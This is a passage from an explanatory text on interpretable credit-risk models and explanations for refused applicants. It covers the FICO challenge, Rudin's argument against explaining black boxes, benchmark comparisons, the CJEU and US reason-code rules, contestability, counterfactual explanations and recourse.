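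The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house as they need the money. For each applicant, FICO supplied 23 facts from credit-bureau records, such as the age of the oldest account and the percentage of accounts never paid late. Models had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments in the first 24 months. About half did, because the data covered only people already considered at risk. FICO also wanted predictions to move in a sensible direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, would never raise the predicted risk.

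Accounts differ on what else FICO wanted. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team, led from Duke University, submitted a readable model instead, and an abstract on We Count's web page *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says that the team "did not follow the rules". The team's contest paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says only that the guidelines called for explanations, not necessarily a readable model.

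The Duke team chose an interpretable model because each of the 23 inputs already meant something to a person. The team expected most methods to perform about equally well on data like that. It doubted that FICO would want the model, since a company can profit from a secret formula.

Duke's entry won a special recognition award. First prize went to IBM, whose model was also readable. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin describes it as six questions. According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the scoring considered how long the explanations took to read and how useful they were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction. Those criteria would favour a short list of questions.

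### Ten small scores combined into one

The Duke model works as follows:

1. It divides the 23 inputs into ten groups of one to four related inputs, such as those about late payments.
2. It gives points for each input according to which side of certain cut-offs the value falls on.
3. It adds up the points in each group and converts the total into a probability of default, as if that group were the only information available.
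4. It multiplies the ten probabilities by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a final probability.

One group contains a single input, the external risk estimate, for which higher values are safer. Anyone with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the value is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. Someone with a value of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 points, which this group converts into an 81.9% risk. Someone with a value of 73 gets only the first two, for a total of 0.269. Because none of the additions can be negative, a lower value can never reduce the predicted risk.

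For one example applicant, the model predicted a 95.2% risk of default. The late-payment group contributed the most to the total (1.973), followed by the credit-history-length group (1.947). As in the pneumonia model, these reasons are part of the calculation itself. The external risk estimate appears to be a score that somebody else calculated. If so, a reader can see how the model uses it but not how they arrived at it.

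The team's fuller paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), compares the model with many others. The table shows the AUC of some of these models with the original inputs and with the Duke team's cut-offs.

| Model | With cut-offs | With original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's ten-group model | 0.806 | – |
| The same model without groups | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
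| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

No black box beat the readable model, though the differences among the top five are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the cut-offs, which helped every model. The ten groups added only 0.001, so their value is in making the model easier to read.

The paper criticises IBM's rules for ignoring most of an applicant's credit history and for giving a yes or no where a loan officer would want a probability. It reports that the rules have an accuracy of 71% but an AUC of only 0.62. That AUC looks too low, because a yes-or-no rule's AUC equals its accuracy when half the cases are defaults and ties count as half. It should be about 0.71, which would still be well below 0.80.

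### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses the contest as one example in a broader argument that people should not use black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. Part of the argument is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched a black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

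An explanation can also match every prediction and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be rearrested, and both are correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race might reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model never used race.

This argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but a statement can leave out most of a model and still be true. The Duke team's own entry included such statements, one of which was that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate was at most 63 and who were using at least 73% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. The method that finds these rules needs only a model's predictions, so it would work just as well on a black box. The team calls the rules summaries, not explanations,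 because they don't describe how the model calculates its predictions. Rudin recommends the same change of vocabulary for post hoc methods in general, so part of this dispute is about words. The practical difference with a readable model is that anyone who doubts a summary can check it against the model.

### Why a simple model might be good enough

If readable models were much less accurate, many people would accept imperfect explanations as the price of better predictions. Rudin calls the belief that there is necessarily such a trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs, and offers a reason based on the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one:

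Rashomon set = { models f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

Here ε is the loss of accuracy we are willing to accept. The set's name comes from the film Rashomon, in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If we accept an AUC up to 0.01 below the best in the table above, the set includes logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network, which work in very different ways.

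We can't tell from limited data which of many similar models is truly best, so the Rashomon set is often large. If the set is also varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler model can approximate closely, so a simple, accurate model is likely to exist.

Even a set of millions of accurate models might not include a simple one. That it probably does is Rudin's hypothesis, supported by the fact that different methods often get similar scores on the same table. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computing and expertise. And models in the set can disagree about individuals, so two lenders using equally accurate models might refuse different people.

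Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Accuracy measured on clean data doesn't reflect this disadvantage of the complicated model.

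### What newer benchmarks show

In the Duke team's comparison, the people who tuned the black boxes had also designed the readable model, which is a common weakness in this field. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a more neutral test in *TabArena*. They compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and, where possible, worked with each model's inventors to tune it. For six of the datasets, the table compares the AUC of the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the additive model from the pneumonia section, with that of CatBoost, a black box built from decision trees.

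| Task | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (the contest data) | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Faults in trucks | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Diabetes patients returning to hospital | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Biological effects of molecules | 0.866 | 0.874 |
| Employees' access requests at Amazon | 0.842 | 0.883 |

On the contest data, the interpretable model, an EBM, again loses no accuracy. XGBoost scored 0.797, compared with 0.782 on the original inputs in the Duke paper, so the Duke team probably didn't get the best performance from it. On the next four tasks, the EBM loses less than 0.01.

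The Amazon data are the exception. Most of their inputs are code numbers for things like managers and job roles. These numbers mean little to a reader, but CatBoost specialises in such inputs. The exception fits Rudin's condition that the inputs be meaningful. Readability alone doesn't explain the gap, since plain logistic regression beat the EBM with a score of 0.851.

The EBM also performed about as well as XGBoost on two other benchmarks in Liyanage and Thayasivam, scoring 0.928 to XGBoost's 0.927 on predicting income, while both scored 0.981 on detecting card fraud. After using machine learning to challenge its own US credit score, FICO wrote that highly predictive models need not be black boxes, at least in credit scoring.

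Tabular foundation models are now strong competitors alongside boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a great many tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the rest without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that such models did best on small datasets. On the bank-customer data, TabPFNv2, one such model, scored 0.874, 0.010 better than the EBM. Its developers have since released *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). These models are harder to interpret than boosted trees because each prediction depends on the whole table through many layers of calculation.

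Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, try to keep most of this accuracy in a readable form. Their method fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Across 386 tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

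This resembles LIME, which also fits a simple model around one case. But LIME's simple model only describes a black box's decision, while this one makes the decision, so its coefficients show exactly how the final calculation works. They don't show why the foundation model treated those past cases as similar. Each person also gets a different equation, so someone looking for a fault like the asthma rule would have no single asthma coefficient to inspect.

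### Where readable rules lose accuracy

An average can hide cases where a readable model does worse. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, looked for such cases in the allocation of donated kidneys. In the United States, almost three in ten kidneys from deceased donors never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while officials offer them to one person after another. Officials can skip the queue for a kidney that will be hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

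The researchers predicted the probability p that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a loss of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a loss of 0.5 to skipping the queue needlessly. The expected loss is then 1 − p for keeping to the queue and 0.5p for skipping it, so skipping is better when p is below 2/3.

The two readable models were a decision tree and a set of 80 rules. Each model made a recommendation only if its whole margin of error for p lay on one side of 2/3. The table compares the penalty for their mistakes with the penalty for XGBoost's on 21,574 test kidneys.

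| Readable models | Share of kidneys | Extra cost compared with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sure, and in agreement | 79.4% | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree sure | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set sure | 6.4% | 20.0% |
| Neither sure, or in conflict | 6.5% | None, because XGBoost decided |

Overall, the readable system cost 9.1% more, and about two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model gave a confident prediction. XGBoost was also less accurate on those kidneys, at about 65%, compared with 85% where both readable models agreed. A hospital could therefore use readable rules for the clear cases and send the rest to an expert or a more complex model.

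In exchange, people can check 113 rules instead of thousands of decisions. The researchers tried this with an AI agent, which compared the rules with medical research and suggested reversing eight of them. Six concerned donors with sudden kidney damage. Surgeons have often refused these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that many work well. As with asthma, the models had accurately learned a past practice that may not be worth repeating. However, the researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules of this kind, and no clinician has yet confirmed its suggestions.

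### When a small gap matters

The evidence so far comes from tabular data. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several writers expect interpretability to cost accuracy in medical AI, much of which works on images. A single pixel means little by itself, as does a single letter in a text, so an additive model of either would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin accepts that simplicity has to mean something else for images and describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But nobody can follow how the network computes the resemblance, so a viewer can't tell whether it matched two heads by colour, shape or lighting.

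Rudin also claims that Zech and colleagues' X-ray shortcut would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable or even an explained model. That goes too far, because many COVID-19 researchers published heatmaps without reporting a shortcut.

Even on tabular data, a small gap in benchmark accuracy can have large consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people apply to a lender each year, that 10% of them would default, and that the lender approves the 800,000 who look safest. If risk scores follow bell curves, the lender approves about 42,500 people who will default when it uses a model with an AUC of 0.80, and about 44,200 when it uses one with an AUC of 0.79. At a loss of $10,000 each, the extra 1,700 defaults cost about $17 million a year. In the kidney study, the readable system flagged 1,920 of 2,738 good-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, while XGBoost flagged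 2,079. Flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee a transplant, but the difference of 159 is still a large number of missed opportunities for one.

A lender can't assume that it faces such a gap, since the EBM matched the boosted trees on the home-equity data. It also can't easily rule one out with a small test, because in the Duke team's comparison the AUC of a single model typically varied by about 0.025 from one group of 1,000 test applicants to the next. A large lender has enough past loans to measure the difference properly. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that outsiders can judge whether the gap justifies the secrecy.

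## Telling a refused applicant why

In both Europe and the United States, applicants refused by a lender have a legal right to some kind of answer about why, whether the lender chose its model for accuracy or for readability. The leading European case on this right concerns a phone contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments to businesses. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more. It had already sent her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

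The information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken data protection law. The company told CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the company had complied, so CK sued again.

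Vienna's Administrative Court now had to work out what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value, as when a model treats everyone in one age band alike

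The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the law required this much disclosure.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and on 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. A company has to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result.

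The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the calculation that led to CK's refusal, even if it described a different one. The right covers the result as well as the general workings of the system, so a global explanation alone probably won't be enough.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain its model, however complex, so that people can give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons. Most borrowers would learn little even from the three-input loan equation unless somebody also told them the pass mark and the values the lender had recorded for them.

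The court suggested, as one possible solution, telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the refused loan applicant could learn that a request for $14,000 instead of $30,000 would have succeeded.

The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy now has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct right to see how much weight an agency gives each fact. But an independent authority or court can now compare the explanation with the real calculation, which CK could not do herself.

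The GDPR right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid it by buying a score from an agency and having an employee approve the result. The CJEU largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it.

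### Reason codes in the United States

American law requires less detail but is more specific about the form of the explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them. The Act is implemented by Regulation B, for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible. According to the Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

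Lenders usually answer with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "delinquent credit obligations". The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

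A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. In the notice, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can probably guess that the period was too short, but "age of automobile" could mean that the car was too old or too new.

### Calculating the reasons

To choose the reasons, a lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with those of another group and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The commentary allows that group to be either all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

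The applicant in the loan example earns $40,000, asks for $30,000 and has missed two payments. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000, asks for $24,000 (slightly more than in the earlier example, so that no two reasons tie) and has missed 0.5 payments. Suppose the average applicant who narrowly passes earns $45,000, asks for $20,000 and has missed one payment. The table shows the points each factor adds to the score.

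| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall | Applicants who narrowly pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Loan size | −3.0 | −2.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The main reasons for refusal are missed payments and then income if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but loan size and then missed payments if the comparison is with people who narrowly passed. If the lender reports two reasons, the notice will mention either income or loan size, depending on the comparison group. Both notices are true and both methods are lawful, and the commentary gives no guidance on choosing between them.

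The average applicant in this example is well above the pass mark, so a comparison with that average shows how the refused applicant differs from a typical one. Someone who wants to know what they needed for approval learns more from a comparison with people who were narrowly approved. Here the comparison with the average would leave out loan size, even though asking for a smaller loan is this applicant's easiest way to get approved.

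### Reasons from a black box

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. This is true of the loan equation and the additive models described earlier, so a lender can take the reasons directly from the model. A random forest has no such points, so a lender using one needs a post hoc method such as SHAP. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, Shapley values measured against all applicants equal the shortfalls in the table. A random forest has no true shortfalls to compare them with, so it is hard to say whether the results are "substantially similar" to those of an approved method.

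*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that these methods can't support any real challenge, because they can give different reasons in very similar cases and because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model. Patel's census experiment did show this instability. But the paper goes too far when it says that such explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the decision. Both methods work from the model's outputs, and exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

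How much this matters in lending depends on how well the explanation tools work. FinRegLab, an American research group, and Stanford researchers tested tools from seven companies, along with free ones such as SHAP and LIME, in a study published in 2022. Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove a refusal, but others did less well, and no single tool was best on every test. A lender can get useful reasons from a black-box model, but it has to check its tool first, and an applicant who reads the notice can't tell whether the lender did.

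### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, with no exception for black-box models. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that this applies even when lenders use complex algorithms that make the reasons hard to identify. In 2023 it added that lenders can't simply tick boxes on a sample form if the result doesn't accurately tell people why they were refused. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, which removed the agency's interpretation but not the legal duty.

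In late 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that make lending unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Reason codes are little help to applicants in spotting proxies. Even if a notice accurately cites "length of employment", one applicant can't tell from it whether that factor shuts out a whole group, though an examiner with thousands of decisions can.

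Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions about jobs and housing as well as credit. It would have required businesses that used AI in a decision against someone to give their reasons, let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. The state has since postponed and amended the law, which now takes effect in January 2027.

The EU now has three overlapping rights to an explanation. One is in the GDPR and another is in the new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment whenever automated processing of their data is "involved", a much lower bar than the GDPR's "solely". It covers credit, so someone refused a phone contract, as CK was, would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

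The third right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Its rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for systems like credit scoring. Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it may do little for applicants before then.

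The delay may hardly matter to borrowers. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that this leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act's right could be more important in areas such as hiring. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls this right essential for holding companies to account in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

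### Finding wrong data

Giving refused applicants a reason can help them find mistakes in their records. Suppose that the two missed payments in the loan example belong to another person with the same name. Removing one raises the applicant's score from −1.6 to −0.8, which is still a refusal. Removing both raises it to 0, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant would know to check the payment records if the refusal notice cited missed payments, but not if it cited only loan size and income.

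The notice needn't say how many missed payments the lender counted, so the applicant also has to see the file. Separate American rules, issued by the Federal Reserve Board (2011), require a lender that relied on a credit report to name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant about the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score. These rights depend on how the lender obtained the data, as PYMNTS points out in the case of a borrower refused over a rental history.

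European law similarly separates the right to check one's data from the right to an explanation. In CK's case, the CJEU noted that people can check their data under the general right of access. That right also covers the credit profile a company has created about someone, so CK could ask for the profile that led to the refusal.

Errors in credit files are common enough for this to matter. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three national credit bureaus with expert help. About 26% found and disputed at least one error that could affect their credit. About 21% got a bureau to change something, and 13% saw their score change. For around 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a lower risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan. Most errors made no such difference. The figures are old, but they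 come from real corrections rather than people's opinions of their own files.

Finding the mistake isn't always enough, because the applicant may also need to show how much it mattered. Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was up for parole in 2016 when he noticed a wrong answer on his assessment for COMPAS, the risk score discussed in the previous section. The law professor Rebecca Wexler, who reported the case in 2017, explains that the company kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the error had raised his score, and the parole board turned him down.

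Rodriguez already knew which input was wrong and needed someone to rerun the model with the right one. Anyone can do that with a readable model, as the calculation with the missed payments shows. The owner of a black box can also make this possible, without revealing the formula, by letting people enter corrected values and see the new result.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) recommend this kind of access. They distinguish between a person who accepts a refusal and wants to know what to change, and one who believes the refusal was a mistake and wants to overturn it. They argue that the usual explanation methods do little for the second person.

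Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. The applicant could fairly object that this makes no sense, but even if the objection is right, it shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere close to this applicant's case. The refusal could still be correct. Similar results have been proved for two other methods, including counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. If a nearly identical person would have got the loan, one of the two decisions may be wrong, but the mistake could be approving the other person. Sometimes both decisions are correct, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18.

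Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Wrong inputs.** The applicant proves that the recorded data are false, and the model approves the corrected application.
- **Neglected facts.** The applicant provides relevant information that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay.
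- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Other models that the lender could just as well have chosen would have approved the application.

The last of these draws on the Rashomon set from the previous section. If a lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, 70 might refuse an applicant and 30 approve. The 70 are wrong if the applicant should be approved, and the 30 are wrong if not, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging this applicant.

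That argument strongly supports giving borderline cases to a person, but it is weaker support for overturning a refusal. The 30% applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows what it decided. Once the applicant has been refused, the refusal is either right or wrong, and if refusing was correct, all 70 models that refused were right.

Applicants have the strongest case when the model used wrong inputs, because a lender that rejects the corrected result has to doubt its own model. Facts that the model neglected are harder to deal with. The researchers prove that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of mistakes, but the proof assumes that the lender knows exactly what each new fact implies about repayment. A real lender has no model for a letter about a hospital stay, so a person has to judge it. All three proposals also cost money, and letting people query a model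 could expose how it works. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if a lender can't support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactual explanations give people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It concludes that they can serve this purpose better with additional procedural support. It also cites a concern that laypeople may lack the statistical and specialist knowledge needed to understand such explanations properly.

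### Explanations that comply but don't help

Górski calls much of what applicants receive a "regulatory fiction" because it formally satisfies transparency rules but has no real effect. A statement that age contributed 40% towards a refusal might be accurate and still give a borrower nothing to act on or dispute. Before the CJEU's ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had accepted even less, requiring a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases. A model can give income half the weight in general and still refuse a particular person because of their credit history. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly describes the rights themselves as reassuring but ultimately misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are so different.

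Górski proposes requiring a justification modeled on a court judgment, which would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, then show how they lead to the decision. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but a judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to answer an applicant by pointing to an agency's score.

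The evidence that technical explanations confuse people is thinner than this argument suggests, because several of the studies Górski cites tested lawyers rather than borrowers. And if a bank can write a persuasive justification without regard to what its model computed, it may give a plausible but false explanation, as Lipton found in human decisions where "leadership" stood in for race. The CJEU guards against this by requiring banks to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a bank would need to describe the calculation truthfully and also argue that it was reasonable. Górski reports that banks often choose models simple enough for specialists to interpret, but mainly to help their developers improve the models rather than to explain decisions to customers.

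## Telling a refused applicant what to change

An applicant refused for missed payments can't learn from the notice how many fewer would have been enough, or whether something else would have been easier to change. People can find out by trial and error with credit-score simulators, such as the Credit Karma tool mentioned earlier, but they have to guess which changes to try. With a simple model, the lender can work out the answer directly. Cloudera Fast Forward imagines a lender telling a borrower, "Given your income, you are asking to borrow $1,000 too much."

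In the loan example, the refused applicant earns $40,000, asks for $30,000, has missed two payments and scores −1.6, while approval takes a score of 0. Any one of these changes would be exactly enough:

- earning $32,000 more (32 × 0.05 = 1.6)
- borrowing $16,000 less (16 × 0.10 = 1.6)
- having both missed payments drop off the record (2 × 0.8 = 1.6)

Borrowing less is probably the easiest change, but as the previous section showed, a notice that gives only two reasons, chosen by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, would leave out loan size. That comparison doesn't account for how much the applicant could change each factor, or how hard that would be.

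### The smallest change that reverses a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that lenders have a computer search for the smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan, and give it to the applicant as a counterfactual explanation. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its formula.

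The computer looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the two applicants. The computer keeps increasing the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

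where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, or how far a typical person's value is from the middle value. Dividing by it puts dollars and missed payments on a common scale. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

Suppose the typical deviation is 20 for income (in thousands of dollars), 8 for loan size and 1 for missed payments. The distances for the changes listed above are then 32/20 = 1.6, 16/8 = 2 and 2/1 = 2, so the "smallest" change is to earn 80% more. If the typical deviation for loan size were 16, borrowing less would have a distance of 1 and become the smallest change, even though the applicant is the same. The smallest change is therefore not always the easiest one for the applicant to make.

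The search can also suggest impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues tested it on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a poorly scaled distance, one explanation changed a student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. With a better distance, the explanations for both black students in the sample included being white. Students can't change their race, but these explanations showed that the network's predictions depended on it, which would help someone contest a decision.

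### Searching only for feasible changes

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can actually control. Their method for linear models works as follows:

1. For each input, list the values the person could move to. Age stays fixed, for example, education can only go up, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number.
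2. Give each move a cost, such as the number of percentiles by which it would shift the person within the population.
3. Have a solver find the cheapest combination of moves that reaches the pass mark, or prove that none exists.
4. Rule out that combination of inputs and search again, to build up a list of alternatives.

Without the proof in step 3, an applicant who has no way to get approved may waste years trying. In experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

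A readable model doesn't guarantee recourse. In the loan equation, someone who earns $40,000 and has missed five payments would score −1.0 even if they asked for $0, so asking for a smaller loan can't get them approved. With a linear model, everyone could get approved if they could change every input without limit. But if even one input can't be changed and the others can only change within limits, some people may have no way to get approved.

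Ustun and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained nine versions of logistic regression that differed in how strongly the training discouraged the use of many inputs. Their error rates were nearly the same, but the versions that used more inputs gave everyone a route to approval, and some of the others did not. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people can eventually recover. For the median person who did have a route, the largest change needed in any one input rose from 20 to 39 percentiles as the model used fewer inputs.

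Recourse also depends on who is in the training data. Using data on 150,000 borrowers, the researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or over, and set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median score for how much they would have to change to be approved was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The lender could not have seen this difference from an overall accuracy figure.

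### Reasons without recourse

Lenders that use black-box models often choose reason codes with SHAP or LIME. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, checked how often those reasons identify a change that would get the applicant approved. They trained models on three public datasets: 5,842 applicants from the home-equity contest, 1,000 German bank customers and 120,268 people from Give Me Some Credit, another public contest. For each refused person, they listed the four inputs with the highest SHAP scores and tested every allowed change to each input to see whether it would be enough for approval.

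The table shows percentages of refused applicants. People missing from its first two columns of figures needed to change at least two inputs together.

| Data and model | No route to approval | Could succeed by changing one input | SHAP list included such an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 22.7 |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 17.7 |
| German bank, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
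| German bank, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 0.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 53.2 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 56.7 |

With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no input that would have been enough by itself to reverse the refusal. But 59% of these applicants had no such input. Among those who did, SHAP listed one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. On the German data, SHAP almost always failed, partly because only nine of the 36 inputs were changeable. Restricting SHAP to changeable inputs raised its success rate with logistic regression from zero to 34.9% of all refused applicants, still less than half the highest possible rate.

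Cheon and colleagues call these lists "reasons without recourse". The phrase is slightly too harsh for applicants who needed to change several inputs, since the list might include one of those inputs. A reason the applicant can't change can also be the true reason for the refusal, and seeing it can alert them to an error in their file.

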